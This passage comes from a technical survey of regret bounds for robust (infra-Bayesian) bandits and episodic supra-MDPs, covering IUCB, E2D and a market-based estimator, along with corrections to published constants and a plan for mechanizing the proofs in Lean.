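$$\tilde O\big(RS^{-1}D_Z^2D_W^{5/6}\sqrt T + D_Z^2C\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of arms does not appear, because IUCB only ever pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis.

Theorem 6.2 covers distributions on a finite set $\mathcal B$. It replaces the last term of the bound by

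$$\frac C2\Big(\frac{2e|\mathcal B|}{D_W+1}\Big)^{D_W+1}T^2(T+1)\,e^{-\eta^2/(2R^2)},$$

so every constant is explicit. For the bird, the bound at a million rounds is about 39 million, although regret cannot exceed 400,000. It only becomes useful after more than ten billion rounds. Later work on robust linear bandits improves the rate.

A logarithmic bound holds if the class has a positive *gap*. Suppose $\theta$ is the truth, but a hypothesis $\theta'$ promises at least as much, and its best arm $x'$ is not optimal under $\theta$. The gap $g$ is the largest number such that, for every such pair, the mean outcomes that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ allow for $x'$ are at least $g$ apart. Theorem 6.3 then bounds the regret by

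$$c_0D_Z^2\Big(\frac{256\,S^{-1}(S^{-1}+1)(D_Z+1)^2\eta^2}{g}+C\Big)\ln\frac{144\,D_Z^3R}{Sg}$$

plus the last term of Theorem 6.1. With the same choice of $\eta$, this grows like $R^2S^{-2}D_W^{5/3}D_Z^4\,g^{-1}\ln T$, up to logarithms of the other quantities.

If the bird knew that one lever gives seeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.5, but not which is which, the gap would be 0.6. If every pair of probabilities is possible, the gap is 0. A gap between guaranteed values is therefore not enough, but Kosoy shows that it is enough for the best arm's guaranteed value to exceed the *highest* expected reward of every suboptimal arm.

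### Lower bounds

Three families of examples show that the regret bound must depend on $D_Z$, $S$ and $R$. In each family, the result holds for every policy, with regret averaged over a uniformly random hypothesis.

For the dimension, Kosoy uses a 2008 result by Dani, Hayes and Kakade about ordinary linear bandits. The arms are the points of a product of $n$ circles, and for $T \ge \max(n^2/16,\,256)$ the average regret is at least

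$$\frac{n\sqrt T}{2304}.$$

The dimension is proportional to $n$, so the regret must grow at least like $D_Z\sqrt T$. The upper bound has $D_Z^2$.

The example for $S$ has arms on the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^D$, with $D \ge 4$, and outcomes in a cone over a ball. Each hypothesis is a hyperplane that makes a small angle with the base of the cone. For a parameter $\alpha\in(0,\tfrac14]$, the average regret is at least

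$$\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi(2D-1)}}\Big)\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{1+2\alpha}\Big)^{T}T^{\frac{D-3}{D-1}}-\frac12,$$

while $S$ shrinks no faster than in proportion to $\alpha$. In the proof, nature responds to almost every arm with an outcome that costs the agent a little and reveals almost nothing, so the agent has to search the whole sphere. With $\alpha = 1/T$ and $D = 21$, the regret grows like $T^{0.9}$. A bound of the form $f(1/S)\sqrt T$ must therefore let $f$ grow faster than every power below $1/2$.

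As $\alpha$ tends to 0, the hypotheses turn into half-balls, which are defined by inequalities. No single power of $T$ below 1 bounds the regret for such sets in all dimensions, so the restriction to equations can't simply be dropped. The printed definition of the cone also omits the condition $y_1 \ge 0$. Without it, the set is neither bounded nor convex, and any attempt to prove that it is a valid outcome set would expose the problem.

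For $R$, the outcomes form a disc, $D_Z = 2$ and $S = 1$. A parameter $\lambda > 0$ makes $F$ much more sensitive at some arms than at others, with $R \le \lambda+1$. For an angle $\beta$ between $\frac38\pi$ and $\frac12\pi$ that limits the arms and hypotheses, the average regret is at least

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos\tfrac{3\pi}8-\cos\beta\big)\min\Big(\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac\beta\pi\big)(\lambda+1)\tan\tfrac{1}{5\sqrt T}-1,\ T\Big).$$

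At $\lambda = T^{3/2}$ this is linear in $T$, so the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ must grow at least like $R^{1/3}$. The upper bound has a factor of $R$. Nobody has shown whether $D_W$ is necessary.

### What the upper-bound proof needs

Suppose that the true hypothesis is still in $\mathcal H_k$, and let $v^*$ be the best guaranteed value. The optimistic $\theta_k$ promises at least $v^*$, so for the $\tau$ rounds of a cycle

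$$\tau v^*-\sum_t r(x_k,y_t) \;\le\; \tau\,d\big(\bar y,\,K_{\theta_k}(x_k)\cap\mathcal D\big) \;\le\; 4(S^{-1}+1)\,\tau\,\|F(x_k,\theta_k,\bar y)\|.$$

The stopping condition does not hold before the last round of the cycle, so until then the right side is less than $8(S^{-1}+1)(D_Z+1)\eta\sqrt\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $M$ cycles contribute at most $8(S^{-1}+1)(D_Z+1)\eta\sqrt{MT}$, plus at most $C$ for each cycle's last round.

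The proof bounds $M$ using the volume of the convex hull of $\mathcal H_k$. Each cycle makes the set much narrower in some direction, which removes at least $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent, of the volume. A convex set with little volume must be thin in some direction. The argument is then repeated without that direction, in one dimension fewer. When the set is thin in every direction, all remaining hypotheses are nearly equivalent and the regret per round is small.

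| Ingredient | Status for Lean |
| --- | --- |
| Azuma–Hoeffding for adaptively chosen outcomes | available in Mathlib |
| The same bound for runs whose length depends on the outcomes | routine addition |
| Norms on quotient spaces | available, mostly avoidable |
| Comparing an arbitrary norm with a sum of absolute values (Giannopoulos's theorem) | substantial gap, avoidable |
| The inequality that introduces $S$ | routine addition |
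| Loss of volume when a convex set is cut | routine, from Mathlib's volume of scaled sets |
| John's theorem on ellipsoids in convex sets | substantial gap, avoidable |
| Measurable choice of $\theta_k$ | substantial gap, or an explicit assumption |

The concentration lemma in the thesis covers a fixed number of pulls, but IUCB decides when to stop by looking at the outcomes. The repair is to fix the start and end of a possible run, and replace each deviation by 0 once the agent has switched arms. The deviations still have mean 0 given the past, so Azuma–Hoeffding applies, and a union bound covers all starts and ends. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) has an inequality that covers all lengths up to $N$ at once. If each $X_t$ has mean 0 and is $\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian given the earlier ones, then

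$$\mathbb P\Big(\max_{n\le N}\sum_{t\le n}X_t > x\Big) \le e^{-x^2/(2N\sigma^2)}.$$

Because it allows short runs the same deviation as long ones, the union bound gives a better result here.

Giannopoulos's theorem extends concentration from single coordinates to all directions in $\mathcal W$, and it produces the exponent 5/6 in Theorem 6.1. A finite grid does this more simply. Some $5^{D_W}$ linear functionals approximate, to within $1/2$, every functional of norm at most 1 that vanishes on $K_\theta(x)$. Applying Azuma–Hoeffding to each gives, for a run of $\tau$ pulls under the true $\theta$,

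$$\mathbb P\big(d(\bar y,K_\theta(x))\ge\varepsilon\big) \le 5^{D_W}e^{-\tau\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

This removes the unspecified constant $c$ and improves $D_W^{5/6}$ to $D_W^{1/2}$ in the final rate. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean development for statistical learning theory, already handles such grids with covering numbers, but its main concentration results are about Gaussian and sub-Gaussian processes rather than outcomes an opponent chooses.

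The proof can avoid John's theorem too. Suppose a convex set in $D$ dimensions has width at least $w$ in every direction. Starting from any point of the set, one can repeatedly pick another at distance at least $w/2$ from the plane through the earlier ones. The resulting $D+1$ points span a simplex, which contains a parallelepiped of volume at least $(w/2D)^D$. Mathlib has the formula for the volume of a parallelepiped. The proof also uses John's theorem to compare the norm on $\mathcal Z$ with a Euclidean one. A similar choice of basis vectors can replace it there, with worse constants and extra logarithms.

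The published count of cycles also omits the final cut in each dimension and the cycle still running at time $T$, which together add at most $D_Z+1$ cycles. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt T$, the printed bound is still correct. When $D_Z \ge 2$, rounding $D_Z(D_Z+1)/2$ up to $D_Z^2$ leaves enough room. When $D_Z = 1$, all hypotheses are equivalent, so there is nothing to learn.

Basu's Lean proof for the linear-bandit algorithm OFUL takes 510 lines. Basu describes the development's 12 axioms as standard matrix results that Mathlib lacks, such as the Woodbury identity. A proof for IUCB would need more geometry than the one for OFUL, so IUCB is a poor place to start.

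### A first theorem to mechanize

A much smaller theorem covers finitely many arms with arbitrary credal sets. Kosoy omits this case because algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle it. UCB also handles it, but the proof differs from the usual one.

Let there be $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent first pulls each arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward plus $\sqrt{\log T/n}$, where $n$ is its number of pulls so far. Then for every choice of credal sets and every copolicy,

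$$Tv^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big] \le K+1+\sqrt{KT\log T}.$$

For the proof, let $x^*$ be an arm with guaranteed value $v^*$. Given the past, each of its rewards has mean at least $v^*$. By Azuma–Hoeffding, the average of its first $n$ rewards is below $v^*-\sqrt{\log T/n}$ with probability at most $T^{-2}$. With probability at least $1-1/T$, this does not happen for any $n \le T$, and the score of $x^*$ is never below $v^*$.

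Now consider the last time the agent pulls some arm, after $n$ earlier pulls with total reward $G$. The arm had the highest score, so $G/n+\sqrt{\log T/n} \ge v^*$, and therefore

$$nv^*-G \le \sqrt{n\log T}.$$

The last pull adds at most 1 to the regret. Summing over the arms gives at most $K+\sqrt{KT\log T}$. The unlikely case where the score of $x^*$ drops below $v^*$ adds at most $T\cdot\frac1T = 1$. $\square$

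The proof uses concentration only for the best arm, and only in one direction. The other arms can behave in any way, because the agent abandons an arm once the rewards it has actually paid fall too far below $v^*$. In Lean, with the library's `Environment` and `IsAlgEnvSeq` (again a sketch, not compiled code):

```lean
noncomputable def guaranteed (C : Set (Measure ℝ)) : ℝ :=
  ⨅ m : C, ∫ r, r ∂m.1

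def Compatible (C : Fin K → Set (Measure ℝ))
    (ν : Environment (Fin K) ℝ) : Prop :=
  (∀ a, ν.ν0 a ∈ C a) ∧ ∀ n p, ν.feedback n p ∈ C p.2

theorem ucb_infraRegret (C : Fin K → Set (Measure ℝ))
    (hC : ∀ a, ∀ m ∈ C a, IsProbabilityMeasure m ∧ m (Set.Icc 0 1)ᶜ = 0)
    (ν : Environment (Fin K) ℝ) (hν : Compatible C ν)
    (T : ℕ) (hT : 0 < T)
    (run : IsAlgEnvSeq A R (ucbFixed K T) ν P) (a : Fin K) :
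    T * guaranteed (C a) - ∑ t ∈ Finset.range T, P[R t]
      ≤ K + 1 + √(K * T * Real.log T) := sorry
```

`C a` is the credal set of arm `a`, here a set of distributions over rewards. `Compatible` means that nature always picks from the credal set of the arm just pulled. The sets need not be closed or convex, and `Compatible` already rules out empty ones. Somebody would have to write `ucbFixed`, which uses $\log T$ where the library's UCB uses $\log t$, so that a single event covers all rounds.

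For the bird's levers, the bound at a million rounds is about 5,260. The theorem also covers bandits outside the linear class, such as the one Aryal and colleagues used, whose probabilities change and whose arms have guaranteed values of 0.3 and 0.4. UCB runs without the allowed intervals, which their agent was given, and its infra-regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 432, compared with 1,000 for always pulling the first arm.

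The $\sqrt T$ regret bound cannot be improved to a logarithmic one at this level of generality. Suppose one lever has a guaranteed value of 0.5 and the other has no constraint, but the bird doesn't know which is which. Nature can keep the unconstrained lever's mean only $1/\sqrt T$ below 0.5. Telling the levers apart then takes on the order of $T$ pulls, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, even though the guaranteed values differ by 0.5.

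The bound also holds at every round before $T$, so it extends to discounted losses. If the agent sets $T$ to about $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, its discounted infra-regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\,K\log\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

This tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so UCB learns the class of all bandits with $K$ imprecise arms, at an explicit rate.

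## Regret bounds for general robust decision making and tabular reinforcement learning

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a regret bound for any class of hypotheses for which the agent can predict observations well and turn predictions into good decisions. The theorem does not assume that the agent learns about each imprecise arm separately, as in UCB, or that linear equations connect the arms, as in IUCB. A round can be one pull of a lever or a whole episode of a decision process, in which case the action is the agent's policy and the observation is everything that happens in the episode.

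A model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The reward $r(a,o)$ is known and lies between 0 and 1. The guaranteed value $v_M(a)$ and the regret are defined as for imprecise arms, and $v_M^*$ is the largest guaranteed value. An environment can satisfy several models at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them does nearly as well as the best of their guarantees.

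### The robust decision-estimation coefficient

For ordinary models, which give one distribution per action, Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the *decision-estimation coefficient* in 2021. It uses the Hellinger distance $D$, where $D^2(\mu,\nu) = 1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\nu(o)}$. Let $b(a)$ be the distribution the agent currently predicts for action $a$. In a 2023 version by Foster, Golowich and Han, the coefficient is

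$$\min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big\{v_M^*-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[v_M(a)]\;:\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[D^2(b(a),M(a))]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent draws its action from $p$. Models far from $b$ on the actions it tries will soon conflict with the data, so only the nearby ones need low regret. The robust version is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,b) = \min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mu,p}[v_M^*-r_b(a)]\;:\;\mathbb E_{\mu,p}[D^2(b(a)\to M(a))]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

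and $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is its largest value over all $b$. It differs from the original in three ways:

- $D(b(a)\to M(a))$ is the distance from $b(a)$ to the nearest member of $M(a)$, so a vague model can be at distance 0 from many predictions.
- The regret term uses $r_b(a)$, the reward that $b$ predicts, because $v_M(a)$ is only a worst case and the actual reward may be higher.
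- The maximum is over measures $\mu$ on $\mathcal H$ with total mass at most 1. A model that is too far away for the original constraint still counts, with reduced weight.

Suppose the bird predicts seeds half the time from either lever. One model guarantees seeds with probability at least 0.8 from lever 1 and leaves lever 2 unconstrained, and the other reverses the levers. If the bird only pulls lever 1, it never tests the second model, and the regret term is $0.8-0.5 = 0.3$. If it pulls each lever half the time, both models have an expected squared distance of 0.0257. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constraint allows a mass of $0.01/0.0257 = 0.39$, and the coefficient is 0.117. The original constraint would exclude both models and leave a maximum over an empty set. The robust version always allows $\mu = 0$, so it doesn't need a special case for the empty set in Lean.

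If the opponent can change the whole model every round, the original coefficient must be applied to the convex hull of the class, according to *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*. Here the opponent can choose only among the possibilities each model allows, and the class itself need not be convex.

For $K$ arms with arbitrary credal sets, a short calculation gives

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\le\sqrt{2K}\,\varepsilon.$$

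Let $g(a)$ be the amount by which $r_b(a)$ falls short of the best predicted reward. The agent uses *inverse gap weighting*,

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda+2\gamma g(a)},$$

where $\gamma>0$ is a parameter (here unrelated to discounting) and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $a^*$ be the best arm under $M$, at distance $d$ from the prediction. Expected rewards differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times the Hellinger distance, so $v_M^*\le r_b(a^*)+\sqrt2\,d$. Therefore

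$$v_M^*-\mathbb E_p[r_b]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_p[D^2] \le r_b(a^*)-\mathbb E_p[r_b]+\sqrt2\,d-\gamma p(a^*)d^2 \le \frac{K}{2\gamma}.$$

The last step maximizes over $d$ and substitutes the formula for $p$. Averaging over $\mu$ adds at most $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, and setting $\gamma = \sqrt{K/2}/\varepsilon$ gives the result. The proof needs only arithmetic, so this is a good first lemma to mechanize in this part of the theory.

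### From predictions to decisions

The algorithm *Estimations to Decisions* (E2D) receives a prediction $b_t$ each round and draws its action from a distribution $p_t$ that attains the minimum in the coefficient. Two numbers measure the quality of the predictions. With probability at least $1-\delta$ for each bound, and for every true model $M$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{p_t}[D^2(b_t(a)\to M(a))]\le\beta,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{p_t}[r_{b_t}(a)-r_{\theta_t}(a)]\le\alpha,$$

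where $\theta_t$ is nature's actual behavior in round $t$. The second bound limits optimism and does not follow from the first. If a model guarantees at least 0.7 from a lever, nature pays 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is perfectly consistent with the model but always too high.

Theorem 1 of Appel and Kosoy states that, with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$, the regret of E2D under every model in the class is at most

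$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

The term $2T\delta$ covers the cases where one of the bounds fails. Otherwise, let $L_t$ be the expected squared distance of the true model in round $t$. Giving this model mass $\min(1,\varepsilon^2/L_t)$ satisfies the constraint, so

$$v_M^*-\mathbb E_{p_t}[r_{b_t}]\le\max\Big(1,\frac{L_t}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\le\Big(1+\frac{L_t}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H).$$

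The $L_t$ sum to at most $\beta = T\varepsilon^2$, which gives the factor $2T$. The published algorithm also discards models whose accumulated distance exceeds $\beta$. The proof does not need this step, so a mechanization can omit it.

### Predictions from a market

The predictions come from a simulated market called the *Robust Universal Estimator* (RUE). Each model in a finite class has an account, or bettor, with a share of the total wealth. For each action, the market price is the distribution $b(a)$ that minimizes the wealth-weighted sum of $2D^2(b(a)\to M(a))$ over the models. After observing $o$, the market multiplies the wealth of $M$ by

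$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu_M(o)}{b(a)(o)}}+D^2(b(a)\to M(a)),$$

where $\nu_M$ is the member of $M(a)$ closest to $b(a)$. If the price already lies in $M(a)$, this factor is 1, so a vague model rarely bets.

Suppose two bettors each have half the wealth. In the first bettor's model, lever 1 gives seeds with probability at least 0.8, and in the second's, the probability is at most 0.5. The market price for seeds is then 0.658. If seeds come, the first bettor's share rises to 0.558, and if not, it falls to 0.389. Total wealth stays at 1 either way.

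The market also includes two special bettors. One always bets on the uniform distribution, which keeps every price positive. The other is a pessimist that gains when rewards are lower than predicted. It adds a small multiple of the predicted reward to the function that the price minimizes.

Appel and Kosoy took the idea partly from Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by setting prices in a market of traders. Finding those prices requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the traders can respond to a price in any continuous way. In RUE, the bets come from the derivative of a single function, so a price that minimizes the function balances the bets. Such a price exists because a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum.

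The published proof that wealth is conserved differentiates the distance to a set, which takes four lemmas. A formalization can avoid most of this by replacing each set $M(a)$ with its point $\nu_M$ and keeping these points fixed while the price varies. This can only increase the function that the market price minimizes, and it leaves the value at the market price unchanged, so the market price also minimizes the new function. The new function is a finite sum of square roots plus a linear term, and setting its derivative to 0 gives the statement that wealth stays at 1 after every observation.

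Accuracy follows because no bettor can own more than all the wealth. If $M$ is true, the expected value of 1 divided by its wealth factor is at most $1-D^2(b(a)\to M(a))$. Its wealth therefore tends to grow whenever the price is far from $M(a)$. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability:

$$\beta = \ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\qquad \alpha = \sqrt T\Big(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big).$$

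The bound on $\alpha$ comes from the pessimist's wealth and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

A formal proof would need two small repairs. First, the published argument differentiates the squared distance at $\nu_M$, but the derivative is infinite if $\nu_M$ gives some observation probability 0. This is harmless because the closest point gives an observation probability 0 only if every member of $M(a)$ does, and then the observation never occurs. Second, as Appel and Kosoy note, the bound on $\alpha$ holds exactly only in the limit as the uniform bettor's initial wealth tends to 0. Giving one third of the initial wealth to the pessimist, one third to the uniform bettor and one third to the models as a group would yield an exact theorem, with 3 replacing 2 in $\ln2$ and $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$.

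For two levers, 100 models, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, the regret bound is about 21,400. The earlier UCB theorem gives a bound of 5,260 without a list of models, so the general method is not worthwhile for a problem this simple.

For an infinite class, one picks finitely many models such that every model in the class is within some distance $\rho$ of one of them. RUE then runs on enlarged versions of these, each containing every distribution within $\rho$ of the original credal set. If a model in the class is true, so is the enlarged version of a nearby one. This works only because models can be vague. If $N$ models are enough, then

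$$\beta\le2\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}+8T\rho^2.$$

### The lower bound and power laws

Let $\varepsilon_T = 1/\sqrt{T\ln T}$ and $0<p<1$. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)/\varepsilon^p$ tends to infinity as $\varepsilon\to0$, then for every policy and all large $T$, the regret under the worst model is at least a constant times

$$T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal H),\qquad \varepsilon' = \varepsilon_T^{1/(1-p)}.$$

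The known upper and lower bounds nearly match for ordinary models, but not in the robust setting. If the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^a$, and we ignore logarithms and prediction errors, the bounds grow like the following powers of $T$.

| Exponent $a$ | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | just under 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.833 | just under 0.75 |
| 1/10 | 0.95 | just under 0.944 |

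The bounds still determine whether a class is *power-law learnable*, meaning that some policies, which may depend on $T$, keep the regret under every model below a constant times $T^q$ for a single $q<1$. This is stronger than the earlier notion of learnability because it requires a uniform bound and a rate. E2D achieves it if the coefficient is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^a$ for some $a>0$, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves it. A coefficient like $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ shrinks this slowly, although E2D's regret per round could still tend to 0.

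As printed, these two results do not cover a coefficient that keeps alternating between fast and slow decline. The second assumes that $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)/\varepsilon^p$ tends to infinity for every $p>0$, but it only needs this ratio to be unbounded. The lower-bound proof treats each $T$ separately and gives a regret of at least $\tfrac12T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal H)$ whenever $\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal H)\ge57\,(\varepsilon')^p$. If this inequality holds for arbitrarily large $T$, the regret cannot stay below a constant times $T^q$. In Lean, the repair replaces "eventually" with "frequently". The characterization still depends on good predictions being possible, which Appel and Kosoy state as a separate condition.

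### Robust linear bandits

For the linear classes that IUCB handles, Appel and Kosoy improve the regret bound from order $D_Z^2$ to order $D_Z$:

$$\tilde O\big(D_Z(S^{-1}+1)R\sqrt{D_WT}\big).$$

The parameters are the same as in the earlier bound. The sets of actions and observations are now finite, but their sizes do not appear in the bound. The coefficient and $\beta$ each contribute a factor of $\sqrt{D_Z}$. The dependence on $D_Z$ now matches the lower bound for ordinary linear bandits, up to logarithmic factors.

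Several constants in this part are wrong, and the errors would surface only in the proofs.

| Statement | Printed | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension of a class | limit of $N/\ln(1/\rho)$ | limit of $\ln N/\ln(1/\rho)$ |
| Points per side in a grid on $[-1,1]^Z$ with covering radius $\rho$ | $\sqrt Z/(2\rho)+1$ | $\sqrt Z/\rho+1$ |
| Factor in the number of models needed | 4 | 8 |
| Factor in Lemma 8 | 1 | 2 |
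| Factor in Theorem 3 | 16 | about 26 |

The grid formula fails even in one dimension. It gives six intervals of radius 0.1, which cover a length of at most 1.2, but $[-1,1]$ has length 2. The last correction follows from multiplying out the published steps. One of those steps relies on a graphing calculator to bound a ratio by 1.6, and the inequality $\ln y\le y/e$ proves that bound.

For the bird's levers with one or two seeds, the corrected theorem gives a regret bound of about 18 million over a million rounds. This is less than half of IUCB's bound but still too large to be useful. Because there are only two levers, the calculation for $K$ arms gives $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\le2\varepsilon$, which lowers the bound to about 54,000 with the same predictions.

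The linear proof needs a minimax theorem. To bound the coefficient, it lets the agent choose $p$ after seeing $\mu$, and then draws a model from $\mu$ and plays its best action. Appel and Kosoy justify the change of order with Sion's minimax theorem, which covers compact convex sets in general topological vector spaces. With finitely many actions, a much weaker statement is enough (a sketch, not compiled code):

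```lean
theorem minimax {A : Type} [Fintype A] [Nonempty A]
    (C : Set (A → ℝ)) (hC : Convex ℝ C) (c : ℝ)
    (h : ∀ v ∈ C, ∃ a, v a ≤ c) :
    ∃ p ∈ stdSimplex ℝ A, ∀ v ∈ C, ∑ a, p a * v a ≤ c := sorry
```

Each `v` lists the agent's penalty for every action, and `C` contains these lists for all mixtures of models. The assumption `h` is that the agent can keep the penalty at or below `c` if it knows the mixture. The conclusion is that a single distribution `p` keeps the penalty at or below `c` for all mixtures. The proof uses a hyperplane to separate `C` from the open set of lists whose entries all exceed `c`, which is disjoint from `C`. The hyperplane's coefficients are nonnegative, and rescaling them gives `p`. Mathlib has the separation theorem, and the proof does not require `C` to be compact.

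The paper also uses Sion's theorem to relate the coefficient to a version that subtracts $\gamma$ times the squared distance instead of imposing a constraint. The upper bounds use only the easy direction of this relation, which doesn't require a minimax theorem.

### Episodes of a supra-MDP

An episodic supra-MDP (a *robust MDP* in the paper) has $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. For each step, state and action, it gives a credal set over the reward and the next state. From here on, $T$ counts episodes, and $S$ no longer denotes the geometric parameter above. For each episode, the agent chooses a randomized policy that may depend on the step and the current state. The theorem requires that, for each model, nature has a permitted way to keep the expected reward from any step onward at or below 1.

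The class of all such processes is too large to learn by listing models. Each process therefore gets a simpler substitute. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best guaranteed reward from step $h$ onward, and let $a$ be an action that achieves it. A natural substitute keeps only the constraint

$$\mathbb E[r+V_{h+1}(s')]\ge V_h(s)$$

for this action and allows anything after the others. It permits everything that the original process permits, and its guaranteed value is the same. Low regret under the substitute therefore implies low regret under the original.

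In the three-year tiger example, if the reward is (1 − loss)/3, the constraint for year 1 is that managed tigers survive with probability at least 0.94. The constraint for year 2 is that unmanaged tigers survive with probability at least 0.8. The substitute places no constraint on what happens if the tigers are left alone in year 1 or managed in year 2.

For this problem, Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between a prediction and a model by adding up squared Hellinger distances over the steps of an episode. The coefficient is then at most

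$$2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\,\varepsilon.$$

A market similar to RUE has $\beta$ of order $HS^2$ and $\alpha$ of order $H\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Theorem 1 then gives a regret of

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big).$$

The bound on the coefficient covers only predictions that depend continuously on the policy and describe episodes in which the agent follows that policy. Theorem 1, as stated, takes the maximum over all predictions, but its proof uses the coefficient only at the predictions that occur, so a formal version should restrict the maximum to those.

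Appel and Kosoy compare their result with a bound of $\tilde O(H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3})$ by Tian and colleagues (2021), who studied games against an opponent whose actions the learner does not see. That setting is equivalent to Appel and Kosoy's, with nature as the opponent. Tian and colleagues let the total reward in an episode reach $H$, which accounts for one factor of $H$ in their bound, so the table divides their bound by $H$ to put both on the same scale. It uses $H = 10$, $S = 10$ and $A = 5$, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

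| Episodes | Tian and colleagues, rescaled | Appel and Kosoy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 370,000 | 710,000 |
| 50 million | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |
| 1 billion | 37 million | 22 million |

The newer bound grows more slowly with $T$ but depends more strongly on $S$, so it becomes the smaller of the two only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. Without rescaling, the two expressions would appear to cross after only 50 episodes.

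Both also avoid measuring regret against the best policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues showed that this regret can grow exponentially with episode length.

### A fixed point for the policy

The decision rule for supra-MDPs needs a fixed-point theorem, although the market price does not. In each state, the agent must balance immediate reward against information. The right balance depends on how likely the agent is to reach that state and on what it will do later, and both depend on the policy. Appel and Kosoy find a consistent policy with Kakutani's theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem for maps whose values are convex sets. They need set-valued maps because several action distributions might be equally good.

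Inverse gap weighting removes this ambiguity. Let $P$ be the probability of reaching a state, and let $g(a)$ be the shortfall of action $a$ there, including later rewards and exploration bonuses. The agent uses

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda+\tfrac12\gamma P g(a)}$$

and gives the state an exploration bonus of $2A/(\gamma P)$. The rule balances reward and information as well as the published proof requires, and it leads to the same bound on the coefficient. As $P$ tends to 0, $p$ tends to the uniform distribution, so the new policy depends continuously on the old one. All its action probabilities are at least $1/(A+\gamma)$, which keeps the conditional predictions well defined. Brouwer's theorem then gives a policy that the rule leaves unchanged, and the continuity argument becomes simpler too.

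| Ingredient | Used for | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of a continuous function on a compact set | market prices | Mathlib, Isabelle, Rocq |
| Azuma–Hoeffding inequality | bound on optimism | Mathlib |
| Markov's inequality for a product of wealth factors | bound on inaccuracy | short addition to Mathlib |
| Hellinger distance on finite sets | all results | easy to define from Euclidean distance |
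| Separation of convex sets | linear bandits | Mathlib, Isabelle |
| Sion's theorem | published proofs | avoidable here |
| John's theorem on ellipsoids | linear bandits | substantial gap |
| Brouwer's theorem | supra-MDPs | Isabelle; apparently not Mathlib |
| Kakutani's theorem | published proof for supra-MDPs | probably a gap, avoidable |
| Hellinger distance between whole histories | lower bound | substantial gap |

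Linear programming duality, which has formal proofs in both Isabelle and Rocq, would also give the minimax theorem for finite classes. A Lean project could begin by taking Brouwer's theorem as an explicit assumption of the supra-MDP result. The results for finitely many arms need neither theorem.

### Computation

The regret bound comes with no efficient algorithm. The market for supra-MDPs has a bettor for each constraint on a grid. With ten states and a grid spacing of 0.01, there are $101^{11}$, or about $10^{22}$, constraints for each step, state and action. The agent must also find the fixed point before every episode.

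None of this makes the regret proof harder to check. Lean can define a price as "some minimizer" and a policy as "some fixed point" once it has proofs that they exist, and the kernel does not have to compute them. The price and policy must still be measurable functions of the history. One way to ensure this is to round each reward $r$ at random, to 1 with probability $r$ and to 0 otherwise, and let the agent remember only the rounded trajectories. This leaves finitely many possible histories, so measurability is automatic, and expected rewards do not change.

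It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret $\tilde O(\mathrm{poly}(H,S,A)\sqrt T)$. Xie and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ for zero-sum games, but their learner sees the opponent's actions. The equivalent in a supra-MDP would be seeing which distribution nature chose, but the agent sees only the resulting state and reward.

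## The cost of a full mechanization and what it would establish

The infra-Bayesian theorems range from a learnability result that should take about forty lines of Lean to regret bounds that rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Nobody appears to have mechanized any of them, so comparable projects are the best guide to how much work they would take.

### Precedents

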